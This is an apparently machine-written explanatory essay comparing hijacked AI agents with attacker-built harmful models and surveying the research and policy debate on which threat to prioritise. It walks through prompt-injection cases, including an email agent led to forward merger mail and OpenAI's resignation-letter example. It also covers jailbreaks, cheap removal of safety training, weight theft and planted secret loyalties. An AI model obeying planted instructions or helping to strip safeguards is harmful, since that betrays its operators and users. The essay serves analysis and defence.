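# Hijacked AI systems and attacker-built harmful models: two threats compared

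## Two ways for an attacker to obtain a harmful AI system

An attacker can obtain a harmful AI system in two ways. The first is hijacking, which means making a system that someone else runs act for the attacker, against the wishes of its operator or user. For example, if a company lets an AI assistant read and send its email, an outsider might get the assistant to send that email to the wrong people. The second is to use an attacker-built model, which someone with control of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) has made harmful, either by training it from scratch or by altering an existing model.

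A hijacked assistant and an attacker-built model may cause the same damage, but the hijacked assistant has an operator who would want to stop it, and usually a provider who keeps logs and can shut it down. An attacker-built model can run on a machine that only the attacker sees. This difference follows from how developers make models and where they put the safeguards.

### Weights, training and safeguards

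Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It runs examples through the network, checks the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors, repeating this an enormous number of times. The finished model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of weights and some software to run it. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and change the model.

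The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and they apply reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Models learn to refuse requests such as those for help with a weapon mostly during post-training.

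Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same survey's estimate. An attacker who starts from somebody else's finished model avoids nearly all of that cost. Developers can also make a capable model for less than the cost of full training through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, though the method still requires a base model for the student and access to a teacher.

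A model is one component of an AI product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. An agent is a system whose model has tools, such as an email account, a browser or a code terminal, and uses them step by step to pursue a goal that a person has set. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can carry out harmful actions itself.

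Some safeguards are trained into a model's weights as refusals, while others surround the model, such as input and output filters, customer identity checks, account monitoring and bans. The surrounding safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the provider can check every request. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing such models, notes that the developer can neither limit who has access nor constrain inputs and outputs, because users run the model directly. The trained refusals remain, but anyone who has the weights can remove them. Malicious fine-tuning removes them through further training, though the term also covers training a model to be better at a harmful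 skill. Refusal removal, or abliteration, means editing the weights to remove refusals without ordinary retraining. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a released model stays safe when someone tries either method.

### Who controls the weights, and whose instructions count

Two questions separate hijacking from attacker-built models. Who controls the weights? And whose instructions should the system follow?

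At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has set out at length whose instructions its models should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names three kinds of "principal" whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should treat anything else that enters a conversation as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not simply follow them. A model can fall short of this standard, but the standard still gives a definite answer to the second question in the case that matters most for agents, because it gives the sender of an incoming email no say in what the model does.

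The main cases then fall out as follows.

| Case | Who controls the weights? | Should the system follow the attacker? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The provider or operator | No: the attacker is an outsider | Hijacking |
| Stolen account credentials | The provider or operator | No, though the attacker looks like the user | Hijacking |
| Jailbreak by a paying user | The provider | As a customer, yes; for this purpose, no | Neither, neatly |
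| Malicious fine-tuning through a provider's service | The provider holds them, the customer changes them | As a customer, yes; for this purpose, no | In between |
| Weight theft | The thief, once a copy is out | No | Begins as a break-in, ends with a model in the attacker's hands |
| Malicious fine-tuning of an open-weight model | The attacker | Nobody else is in a position to instruct it | Attacker-built |
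| Training from scratch | The attacker | Nobody else is in a position to instruct it | Attacker-built |

Prompt injection is the simplest kind of hijacking. The attacker needs only the ability to change something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker plants instructions there, and the agent follows them because current models take in instructions and data through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that a third party carries out the attack and that the victim is often the system's own user.

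Attackers can also hijack an AI system by an older method, stealing credentials. The attacker logs in with a user's password and gives the agent orders, which may look ordinary. The model has little evidence of the theft, and Anthropic's rules define a user by their role in the conversation, which the attacker now occupies. A model could therefore follow those rules exactly and still work for the attacker. The login system has to prevent this, since better training of the model would do little.

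A jailbreak is a prompt that a model's own user uses to get it to do something it learned to refuse. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the primary user. It puts their purpose in a separate category, "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Jailbreaking technically meets the definition of hijacking, because someone other than the attacker runs the system and it acts against that operator's wishes. But the attacker has not taken over anyone else's role. They are a paying customer and one of the parties whose instructions count, though Anthropic describes the trust users get as less than unconditional. They are authorised to use the system but not in this way, like an employee with a valid building pass who photographs client files.

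In practice, jailbreaking also falls between the two threats. The provider can log the user's prompts and close the account, which it cannot do to the owner of an altered open-weight model. But there is no innocent user who might notice something odd. If the same person jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own hardware, the provider can no longer intervene, and the case differs from an attacker-built model only in that the weights are unchanged.

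*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies threats differently, by the direction of influence between data and models. It puts jailbreaks in the same class as data poisoning (planting bad training examples) and harmful fine-tuning, because in all three the attacker's data acts on a model. This grouping is sensible for studying techniques but less useful for working out who can intervene, because it puts an attack that the provider can monitor in the same class as one that the provider may never learn of.

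Fine-tuning services make it harder to separate hijacking an AI system from building a harmful model. Some providers of closed models let customers train a private version on the provider's own servers, and NIST counts this, like the possession of open weights, as "model control". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced AI, cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. The customer changes the weights without having a copy of them, so the provider, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, can in principle inspect the training examples and delete the altered model.

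Weight theft begins as an intrusion into someone else's system and, once the copy is complete, leaves the thief with a model to run and alter. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a thief who has already compromised the server and reached the unencrypted weights, but must still send a very large amount of data out over the network slowly enough to escape notice. The paper assumes that the thief does this through fake accounts, with the data hidden in the model's responses. Anthropic holds that if someone has stolen Claude's weights, the people now instructing it are not legitimate principals, even if retraining later changes the copy's behaviour.

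### Two meanings of "misaligned"

An aligned model serves the legitimate aims of its developer and users and refuses to do serious harm. A misaligned model has aims that conflict with those of the people it should serve. Here the term covers two very different cases. The model may do exactly what a criminal owner wants, or it may pursue aims that nobody chose, not even its owner, because its training went wrong.

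Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An assistant that obeys a fraudster is therefore aligned with its user but misaligned with nearly everyone else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists an assistant that favours the user at the expense of society as a separate alignment failure from an AI agent that favours itself at the expense of the user.

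Most attacker-built models are obedient, because attackers want to get work out of them. Malicious fine-tuning typically removes a model's refusals, so it follows its owner more readily than the original did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, points out that misuse requires no gap between what the user wants and what the system does, since the user supplies the harmful aim. It also acknowledges that misuse and misalignment can occur together. A criminal's careless retraining could presumably produce a model that usually obeys but sometimes does something unwanted. An owner can also be mistaken about whom a model obeys, because somebody may have trained it to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent owner.

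Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people ask will also do it for people with bad intentions. Their argument concerns future AI with general, human-like ability, and they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. The effect on hijacking depends on what the training teaches. Training a model to serve its proper principals and disregard orders from anyone else should make it harder to hijack, but training that merely makes it more compliant could make hijacking easier.

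In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that draws on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AIs are agents, misusing one amounts to telling it to do something, and what follows looks much the same as if the AI had started on its own. Ngo points out that the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring users and monitoring AI behaviour require many of the same tools, and detecting a model that will suddenly change its behaviour is a similar problem whether or not an attacker planted the trigger. Ngo prefers to speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and leaves open who is in charge within them.

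This seems right for someone watching an attack in progress, but it is less persuasive about causes and remedies. Arresting the owner of an obedient model removes the source of its harmful instructions, but it would not help against a model that had harmful aims of its own.

### One theft by both routes

Suppose a criminal wants the confidential mail of a firm that is negotiating a merger. The firm's staff use an email agent that reads incoming messages, searches mailboxes and sends replies. To hijack it, the criminal proceeds roughly like this:

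1. The criminal sends an employee an email that looks routine and also contains instructions meant for the agent. The firm's mail filter has a chance to catch it.
2. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the agent reads the planted text along with everything else. A detector that screens the agent's reading could raise an alarm here.
3. If the agent takes the text for a command, it searches the mailbox for messages about the merger. In the logs this may look like an ordinary search.
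4. The agent forwards what it has found to an address outside the firm. A rule that a person must approve mail to new recipients would stop the theft at this point, and without such a rule the outgoing message at least leaves a record.

NIST lists this attack, in which an email assistant forwards messages to an inbox the attacker controls, among those that researchers have theorised or demonstrated. Criminals are evidently interested in such attacks, since *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, together named ReLeak, for extracting data through Microsoft's assistant. "Zero-click" means that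 the victim need not click on anything.

The criminal needs an email account and some patience, but no AI model. At first, they can only send the firm a message, as any stranger can. The rest of their access comes from the permissions the firm gave its own agent.

Hijacking an agent is more likely to succeed if the attacker can try repeatedly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Testers tried five malicious tasks on a simulated agent. The average attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to emailing out the contents of the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. This large data theft succeeded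 much less often than the average. The agent ran on a model from October 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The advantage of retrying is probably more durable, because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

With an altered open-weight model, the same theft goes differently:

1. The criminal downloads the model, as thousands of legitimate users do.
2. They retrain or edit it until it no longer refuses to help with intrusions. This happens on their own or rented machines, where neither the model's developer nor the firm can see it.
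3. They connect the model to tools for examining networks and running code, and now have an agent of their own.
4. The agent looks for a way into the firm's mail server, perhaps through a software flaw or a weak password. The firm now has something to notice for the first time, in the form of strange traffic or failed logins.
5. Once inside, it copies the mail out, and a login from an unfamiliar place or a large outgoing transfer may give it away.

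Removing a model's safety training is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites earlier studies in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result with only about a hundred training examples. Those are older models, and the criminal also has to pay for machines to run the model. The break-in is a larger and less predictable expense. It can't be estimated from the cost of removing refusals, because it depends on how well the firm has defended itself and how good the model is at intrusion.

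A schematic formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* helps to put the routes side by side:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

What a user can achieve with AI depends on the user's capability, the AI's capability, and $X$, the external access available to them. This formula is not based on measurements, and it does not assume that AI always helps. In the mail theft, the two routes differ mainly in $X$. A successful hijacker gets access through the firm's agent, which can already use the whole mailbox. The owner of an altered model starts with no access to the firm and has to gain it using their own capability and the model's.

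After the criminal sends the email, every step of the hijacking takes place on systems that the firm or its suppliers run, so defenders have several points at which to catch it. But the theft can look like normal work, because the agent's job is to read and send mail. The firm cannot see the criminal preparing the altered model, but the later steps of that attack look like an ordinary intrusion, which security staff have long experience with.

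A criminal could combine the two routes. CAISI also gave its simulated agent a command line and tested whether planted text could make it download and run a program from an untrusted address. The testers often succeeded. A criminal could therefore use a hijacked agent to gain access to the firm's systems, then continue the attack with their own model.

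## Four views on which threat should come first

A firm worried about its merger mail can defend itself against both versions of the theft. Governments, research funders and AI developers have the harder task of choosing which threat gets money and attention first. They could start by securing the AI systems that people already use, or by keeping attackers from getting their own models. They could treat the two routes as one chain and break it wherever that takes the fewest resources. Or they could sort threats by how powerful the attacker is, regardless of the route.

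Few authors explicitly rank the two threats. Most address related questions, such as how to test agents or whether alignment research can backfire, so their arguments bear on the ranking only indirectly.

### Secure deployed systems first

A hijacker gets whatever model the victim pays for, which may be stronger than any available for download. The hijacker also gets the victim's permissions and other people's trust in the victim. In one of CAISI's tests, planted text instructed an agent to send a personalised email to everyone its user had a meeting with, including a link supposedly to notes from the meeting. A criminal using their own model could produce an equally good email, but would have to break in first to send it from a colleague's real account or find out who was meeting whom.

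CAISI says it does this testing because agents could bring large benefits, for instance by automating scientific research, and people have to identify and measure the security risks to get those benefits. It describes hijacking as the latest version of an old problem in computer security. The weakness is common to agents as a class because current models take in instructions and data together, and CAISI expects it to persist as agents develop.

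CAISI also warns against judging the danger by average success rates, because an attack that rarely works may still do great damage. These are good reasons to take hijacking seriously, but they don't establish that it should come first, because CAISI does not compare it with attacker-built models.

Ngo draws a contrast that helps explain why the scale of deployment matters. A misaligned AI might sit on a single server in the Bahamas, serve a million people from an AI company's servers, or be deployed throughout a major military. Ngo calls these very different threat models but does not rank them. Ngo is discussing misaligned AIs in general and does not mention hijacking, but the contrast applies here too, because an attacker's private model starts with no users and no access, whereas a popular assistant has both.

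The argument from scale carries over only partly, however. One planted email normally hijacks one person's agent for one task and doesn't affect the other million users. To reach them all, the attacker would have to either compromise the provider or plant text where a great many agents will read it. The argument therefore applies better to attacks through popular websites or widely shared documents than to the theft of one firm's mail.

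Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, points out that the consequences of corrupting AI systems get worse as people depend on them more. Yum's example is an AI companion that offers emotional support. A malicious hacker could extract private information from its user, or use the user's trust to influence them.

There is also a practical argument for starting with hijacking, since deployed systems have operators and providers who can fix them. But they may not fix them enough. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in AI safety. A developer will not release a system so unsafe that the developer itself would suffer, and a very safe system does little harm. In between, releasing the system benefits the developer while other people bear much of the risk. The paper is about alignment in general, but agents fit the pattern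 well. If a company makes its agent just resistant enough to sell, and customers then connect it to their mailboxes and bank accounts, partial progress on hijacking could leave more people exposed than before. Supporters of this view can therefore argue for public funding, since the market would stop too early.

### Stop attacker-built models first

The case for starting with attacker-built models is that no provider monitors them and a developer cannot recall weights it has released. Guest and colleagues want developers to keep the ability to make "deployment corrections", which means changing how or whether a model is available after discovering that it is more dangerous than they thought. A developer that hosts its own model can do this quickly. One that has published the weights can release a safer version, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and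 Dung call general access to the weights the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because it gives everyone the fullest possible control over the model.

This affects the order of work as well as the amount. If defenders take an extra year to make agents safe, hijackings continue for that year, but if a developer releases a dangerous model a year too early, attackers have it indefinitely. The model should become somewhat less useful to them as defences improve, but nobody can count on that for every kind of harm.

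Yum's paper in *Philosophy & Technology* is mainly about how many people could build a harmful model and how many would try. It responds to a proposal by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who think "language agents" could make AI easier to align. A language agent, in their sense, has a large language model at its centre and stores its goals, beliefs and plans in text files that people can read.

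As Yum explains the proposal, it addresses three difficulties:

- Developers struggle to express a goal as a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an artificial agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for raising the bottoms of the red bricks. It flipped the red bricks over instead. A language agent can take the instruction in plain words.
- An AI system can learn the wrong goal from its training. One system that had learned to open chests in an environment with few keys went on hoarding keys when there were plenty. A language agent could use common sense to work out how many keys it needed.
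- People cannot easily see why a neural network acts as it does. They can read a language agent's plans.

Yum accepts all this for the sake of argument and draws an uncomfortable conclusion from it. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
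3. If so, they make it more likely that somebody will develop harmful AI systems, and so they will probably do more harm than good.
4. Therefore, language agents make harmful AI systems more likely and will probably do more harm than good.

The first premise comes from the people Yum is criticising, so they can hardly reject it. Yum supports the second by arguing that harmful goals are a subset of goals. If anyone can give an AI system any goal by writing it down, someone who wants to mislead the public can have it produce millions of fake news articles. Yum adds that careless people could also give an agent a dangerous goal, and that a well-meaning person could put one to work for a political party without realising who was running it.

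Yum doubts that a model trained to accept ordinary goals and refuse harmful ones will keep refusing, because people already jailbreak models and hackers will look for ways to remove whatever safeguards developers add. Yum also doesn't expect developers to manage to restrict language agents to responsible users, because algorithms are hard to keep secret, insiders already have access, and malicious people can pretend to be responsible until they pass screening. The second premise is therefore partly an empirical claim about how well safeguards survive attack, and it is more plausible when the attacker holds the model's weights.

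Yum defends the third premise's two claims separately. Harmful systems become more likely because many groups want them. Armies want autonomous weapons, some governments want to control their populations, and criminals want money. Well-aligned AI is also more useful to these groups, as it is to anyone else. Even a false belief that harmful systems had become easy to build might encourage people to try. Yum thinks the largest effect would be on people who cannot program, but expects powerful organisations to benefit too. A group that hesitated to use AI in a bioweapons programme for fear of an accident might go ahead if it could read the AI agent's plans.

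Yum acknowledges that the claim that the harm would outweigh the good is more speculative. Some harms, such as human extinction from a bioweapon, are irreversible, and none of the benefits is permanent in the same way. Legitimate developers have to wait for tests and approvals, which malicious ones ignore. It is also usually easier to cause damage than to sustain a benefit. Yum borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Governments would then have struggled to ban them, and might have had to close every university physics department. Yum thinks language agents could move the world towards a similar position.

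Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum lists good and bad things that aligned AI might do, from better cancer detection to mass surveillance, and weighs one list against the other. But many of them would happen anyway, since they depend on advances in computer vision and language models that do not require anyone to solve alignment. What matters is the difference that an alignment strategy makes. To a first approximation, it improves safety if

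$$P(\text{safe outcome} \mid \text{strategy}) > P(\text{safe outcome} \mid \text{baseline})$$

where the baseline is AI research continuing at its normal pace without the strategy. Kirk-Giannini adds that Yum's list of bad outcomes omits the one that language agents are supposed to prevent, a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system.

Suppose, for illustration, that without the strategy there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and a 2% chance of one from misuse. Assume also that the two catastrophes are equally bad and cannot both happen. If the strategy lowers the chance from misalignment to 3% and doubles the chance from misuse to 4%, the total falls from 8% to 7%, and the world is slightly safer. If misuse still doubles but the chance from misalignment falls only to 5%, the total rises to 9% and Yum is right.

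Yum argues that misaligned AI is often fairly harmless, while a malicious owner's aligned AI would almost always be dangerous. Yum's examples of harmless misalignment are a program for writing Christmas carols that produced nonsense and a virtual assistant that gave unhelpful answers about cheese. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a misalignment catastrophe are thinking of advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended, not simple programs that fail in amusing ways.

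The reply seems successful against the claim that language agents do more harm than good, but it doesn't refute the rest of the argument. Kirk-Giannini agrees that malicious use is a serious risk and that there may be difficult trade-offs. Yum says it would be too rash to avoid language agents entirely, and recommends separate tools for risks that come from people and risks that come from AI systems. Yum's argument is also of limited use for choosing between hijacking and attacker-built models, because it compares malicious use with accidental misalignment and never ranks building a harmful system above hijacking someone else's.

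### Misalignment, misuse and the bad principal

Guest and colleagues use what they call the "bad principal problem" to explain why better alignment would hinder one attacker but help another. If the actor with whom an AI system is aligned wants to misuse it, better alignment makes the misuse easier. The problem does not arise when the would-be misuser is somebody else. For example, a chatbot that is well aligned with its developer is more likely to refuse a user who wants a bioweapon, because the developer doesn't want it to help.

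A hijacker is likewise an outsider, but the owner of an attacker-built model is its principal, so whatever makes models more reliable also makes this one more reliable for its owner. Guest and colleagues mention an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had learned to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. A tester who played an anti-AI radical reported that it suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. OpenAI did not release that version, but someone with the weights of a finished model could try to turn it back into something similar.

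To keep bad principals from getting powerful AI, Guest and colleagues recommend controlling access to the large computing clusters that training requires. They consider it more important to keep malicious actors from getting the weights of models that others have developed, since altering a copy is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. Both measures limit attacker-built models, so this preference does not rank that threat above hijacking. They also list the bad principal problem last of four ways in which alignment work might backfire, ordered roughly by how much harm they expect from each. They still think public institutions should support alignment work, and expect it to be highly beneficial if those institutions take precautions.

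Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the same tension in future AI. A misaligned system may take control from humanity, while whoever directs an aligned one may use it to dominate everyone else. The two authors argue that the second danger does not follow from the definition of alignment. Whether an aligned AI ignores anyone depends on whose goals it serves, and it could serve the goals of every being whose interests count morally.

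They also point out that alignment comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power and still be too hard to direct through an elaborate crime. A poorly aligned AI could remain a takeover risk and still follow a malicious order just once, which might be enough. Alignment may also be static, meaning the AI's goals match its owner's today, or dynamic, meaning they keep matching as the owner's wishes change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a criminal because a long criminal plan usually requires changes along the way.

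So it is consistent to want AI that is safe from both dangers, but they argue that the methods researchers actually use are general-purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Nothing in the method prevents a malicious group from supplying the preferences. Constitutional AI replaces most of those people with a model that judges outputs against written principles, and its inventors at Anthropic conceded that this makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and can make the model more or less honest, for example.

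How much this helps an attacker depends on their access to the model. Retraining it requires at least a fine-tuning service, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which normally only its developer has. Someone who downloads or steals the weights can do both, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat thieves as effectively in the same position as the model's designers.

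They think robustness research is a promising way to reduce the trade-off. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile, and does not give anyone a new way to steer the model. A possible drawback is that a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct. They also suggest AI control, which limits the damage a model can do even if it is trying to get around its safeguards, and governance, such as risk assessments by outsiders before deployment. They think most governance measures reduce one danger without increasing the other. They even consider giving highly capable agents a goal of resisting misuse, though this conflicts with another aim of safety research, building AI that lets people correct it.

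People who want to secure deployed systems also want robustness, because an agent that ignores hostile inputs is harder to hijack. Training for robustness does much less against an attacker who holds the weights and can retrain the model. The trade-off is therefore a reason to worry about attacker-built models, but robustness, one of the more promising ways around it, mostly helps against hijacking.

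### Treat both as one chain

Criminals have no reason to choose between the two methods, even if defenders find it convenient to treat them separately. They can use their own model to write the text that hijacks an agent, and again to follow up after the hijacking. Weight theft also links the two methods, and there is evidence that attackers combine several models in a single operation.

Ngo's idea of "misaligned coalitions" fits this view well, though Ngo does not discuss routes of attack. One of Ngo's parallels between misuse and misalignment is especially relevant to agents. Ngo compares jailbreaking with the hidden messages that researchers worry AIs might pass each other, because in both cases the technical question is whether an input can make an AI do something bad, and it matters little whether a human or another AI wrote it. The same is true of prompt injection.

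Some defences help against both threats. Guest and colleagues suggest using AI to find and patch software flaws before attackers exploit them, and punishing people who misuse AI. A patched mail server resists both an attacker-built model and whatever a hijacked agent installs inside the firm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention "defence in depth", the practice of combining many independent measures because no single one is reliable.

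How much it helps to cut the chain depends on whether the attacker needs both routes or can choose between them. Let $p$ be the chance that a hijacking works and $q$ the chance that an attack with the attacker's own model works, and assume that the two are independent. Then

$$P(\text{both needed}) = pq, \qquad P(\text{either will do}) = 1-(1-p)(1-q)$$

If hijacking an AI system and building a harmful model each have an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker who needs both succeeds 25% of the time, and one who can try both but needs only one succeeds 75% of the time. If better-defended agents halve the chance of hijacking, the first attacker's chance falls to 12.5%, but the second's falls only to 62.5%. In practice the result could be worse, because an attacker who finds agents well defended can put more effort into building a harmful model.

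Calling the two threats a chain is therefore most useful when the attacker needs each link. In the mail theft, either route would have worked, so defenders have to work on both. To decide which to work on first, they still have to know how much each improvement costs and how much it achieves.

### Divide by actor instead

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, divides the problem differently. In a late 2024 note in *Buck's Shortform*, a collection begun in 2019, Shlegeris argued that "AI misuse" covers two fundamentally different threats. In the first, weak actors gain the power to do enormous damage. Shlegeris gives the example of terrorists who use AI to design bioweapons, and cites Aum Shinrikyo, which seriously tried to produce such weapons and failed. This is a large problem only if AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders. In the second, people who are already powerful gain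 much more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to overturn the constitution and stay in office, or the head of an AI company might use it to take over the world.

Developers can hinder terrorists by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but these measures do little to stop a company's own chief executive. To address that threat, Shlegeris suggests security measures aimed at insiders and transparency, so that a small group cannot conspire unnoticed. Better computer security also helps against powerful outsiders who might steal a model. But the commenter jbash objected that the greatest danger from models comes from people who are "fully authorized to misuse them", and Shlegeris adopted the point.

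Shlegeris also objects to a sleight of hand in some discussions. People defend work on refusals by pointing to terrorists, then talk as though it would address misuse in general, including by the companies that pay for it. Fabien Roger, another commenter, thought refusals could still help somewhat against a chief executive. If the company's ordinary model won't help with a takeover, the conspirators need a "helpful-only" version, which isn't trained to refuse, and the company can restrict who gets one. Roger agreed that this would do almost nothing about more ordinary abuses of power, such as increasing surveillance of dissidents.

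Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Gizmodo, Amodei's list of concerns includes "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate items. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

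The newest argument about powerful actors concerns models that work as their makers intend. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods serve whoever chooses the values, and that governments and AI companies can use them for censorship and manipulation. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires companies to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A model learns to refuse them by much the same technique as it learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

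Ball and Hackemann concentrate on governments and large developers because people who fine-tune someone else's model have fewer resources and reach fewer users. They want alignment researchers to continue their work but consider how others might use their methods. They also propose better audits and competition between models.

Their examples are hard to classify as either hijacked systems or attacker-built models. A company that trains its model to mislead the public controls the weights, so if the company is considered an attacker, the model is attacker-built. But the model is also a deployed system with millions of trusting users, and the operator who should stop the attack is carrying it out. People can disagree about when such a company counts as an attacker. Ball and Hackemann reserve "misuse" for cases that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors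 at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

Does the division by actor replace the division by route? It seems rather to cut across it, since actors of either kind can use either route:

| | Hijacking | Attacker-built model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak actor | A small group plants instructions for the agents that help to run a city's water supply | Terrorists remove an open-weight model's refusals and ask it for help with a bioweapon |
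| Powerful actor | An intelligence agency hijacks the agents of a rival government's officials | The head of an AI company has a secret loyalty trained into a model that the government will use |

Each division also misses a case that the other covers. A president who uses the government's own unaltered model to plan a coup has neither hijacked it nor built it, but Shlegeris's scheme clearly covers this case. A criminal who steals a firm's merger mail falls outside that scheme, which is about very large harms such as destroying a city or seizing power. The division by route does cover the theft, and knowing the route at least helps the firm work out where to look.

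However, knowing who the attacker is can reverse which policy makes sense. Ngo notes that people usually discuss bioweapons as a danger from terrorists with open models, but that the worst bioweapons have probably come from states. States will have AI whatever happens to open models, so Ngo suggests that more openness might help defenders. Someone who wants to restrict attacker-built models therefore has to say which attackers they mean.

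### Where the views part

The four views differ less over what would be bad than over what is true of current models, attackers and institutions. Six questions of fact do most to separate them:

1. Can developers make deployed agents hard to hijack? If affordable measures would stop most attacks, there is a strong case for adopting them first. If persistent attackers get through every defence, operators would do better to restrict what agents may do.
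2. Can developers make released weights hard to misuse? If a model's refusals could survive determined retraining, Yum's second premise would be much weaker. If they can't, the decision to release a model is the last point at which its developer has any control.
3. Does the division by route survive theft, copying and planted behaviour? The more easily attackers move between routes, the stronger the case for a joint defence.
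4. What have attackers hijacked and built so far? A threat that already causes losses has a claim on today's budget, although a rare one may still deserve priority if a single success would be catastrophic.
5. Who can detect each threat, and who can stop it? The case for putting attacker-built models first assumes that nobody sees them until they are in use. The case for putting deployed systems first assumes that their operators will notice an attack and want to end it.
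6. Which laws and policies reach each threat? A rule that binds AI companies may do nothing about a criminal with a downloaded model, and neither kind of rule is much use against a government that can exempt itself.

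## Can deployed agents be made hard to hijack?

Developers made AI agents much harder to hijack during 2026. The best models now resist almost all the attacks in a leading benchmark, but in tests, attackers who adapt to their target and keep trying still get through. For a firm with a mail agent, the risk depends on the model and on what the firm lets the agent do.

### How planted text becomes an action

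An agent works in a cycle. The model reads everything it has received so far, decides on a next step and writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to what the model will read next. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes an attack on the company's browser agent that shows how an injection enters this cycle:

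1. The attacker sends the user an email with instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Nothing happens yet.
2. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. In the course of this task the agent comes across the attacker's email, which is now part of the text the model reads.
3. The model chooses its next step on the basis of the whole text, and treats the planted instructions as authoritative.
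4. The agent resigns on the user's behalf and never writes the out-of-office reply.

The cycle repeats after each action, so an injection can keep steering the agent for a long time. OpenAI found this attack with its own automated attacker, which could lead agents through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

Injection works because the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of the mailbox and the model's own earlier reasoning all reach the model as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins and who supplied it, but the model follows them only as far as it has learned to. Database programmers had a similar problem with attackers who typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent separation.

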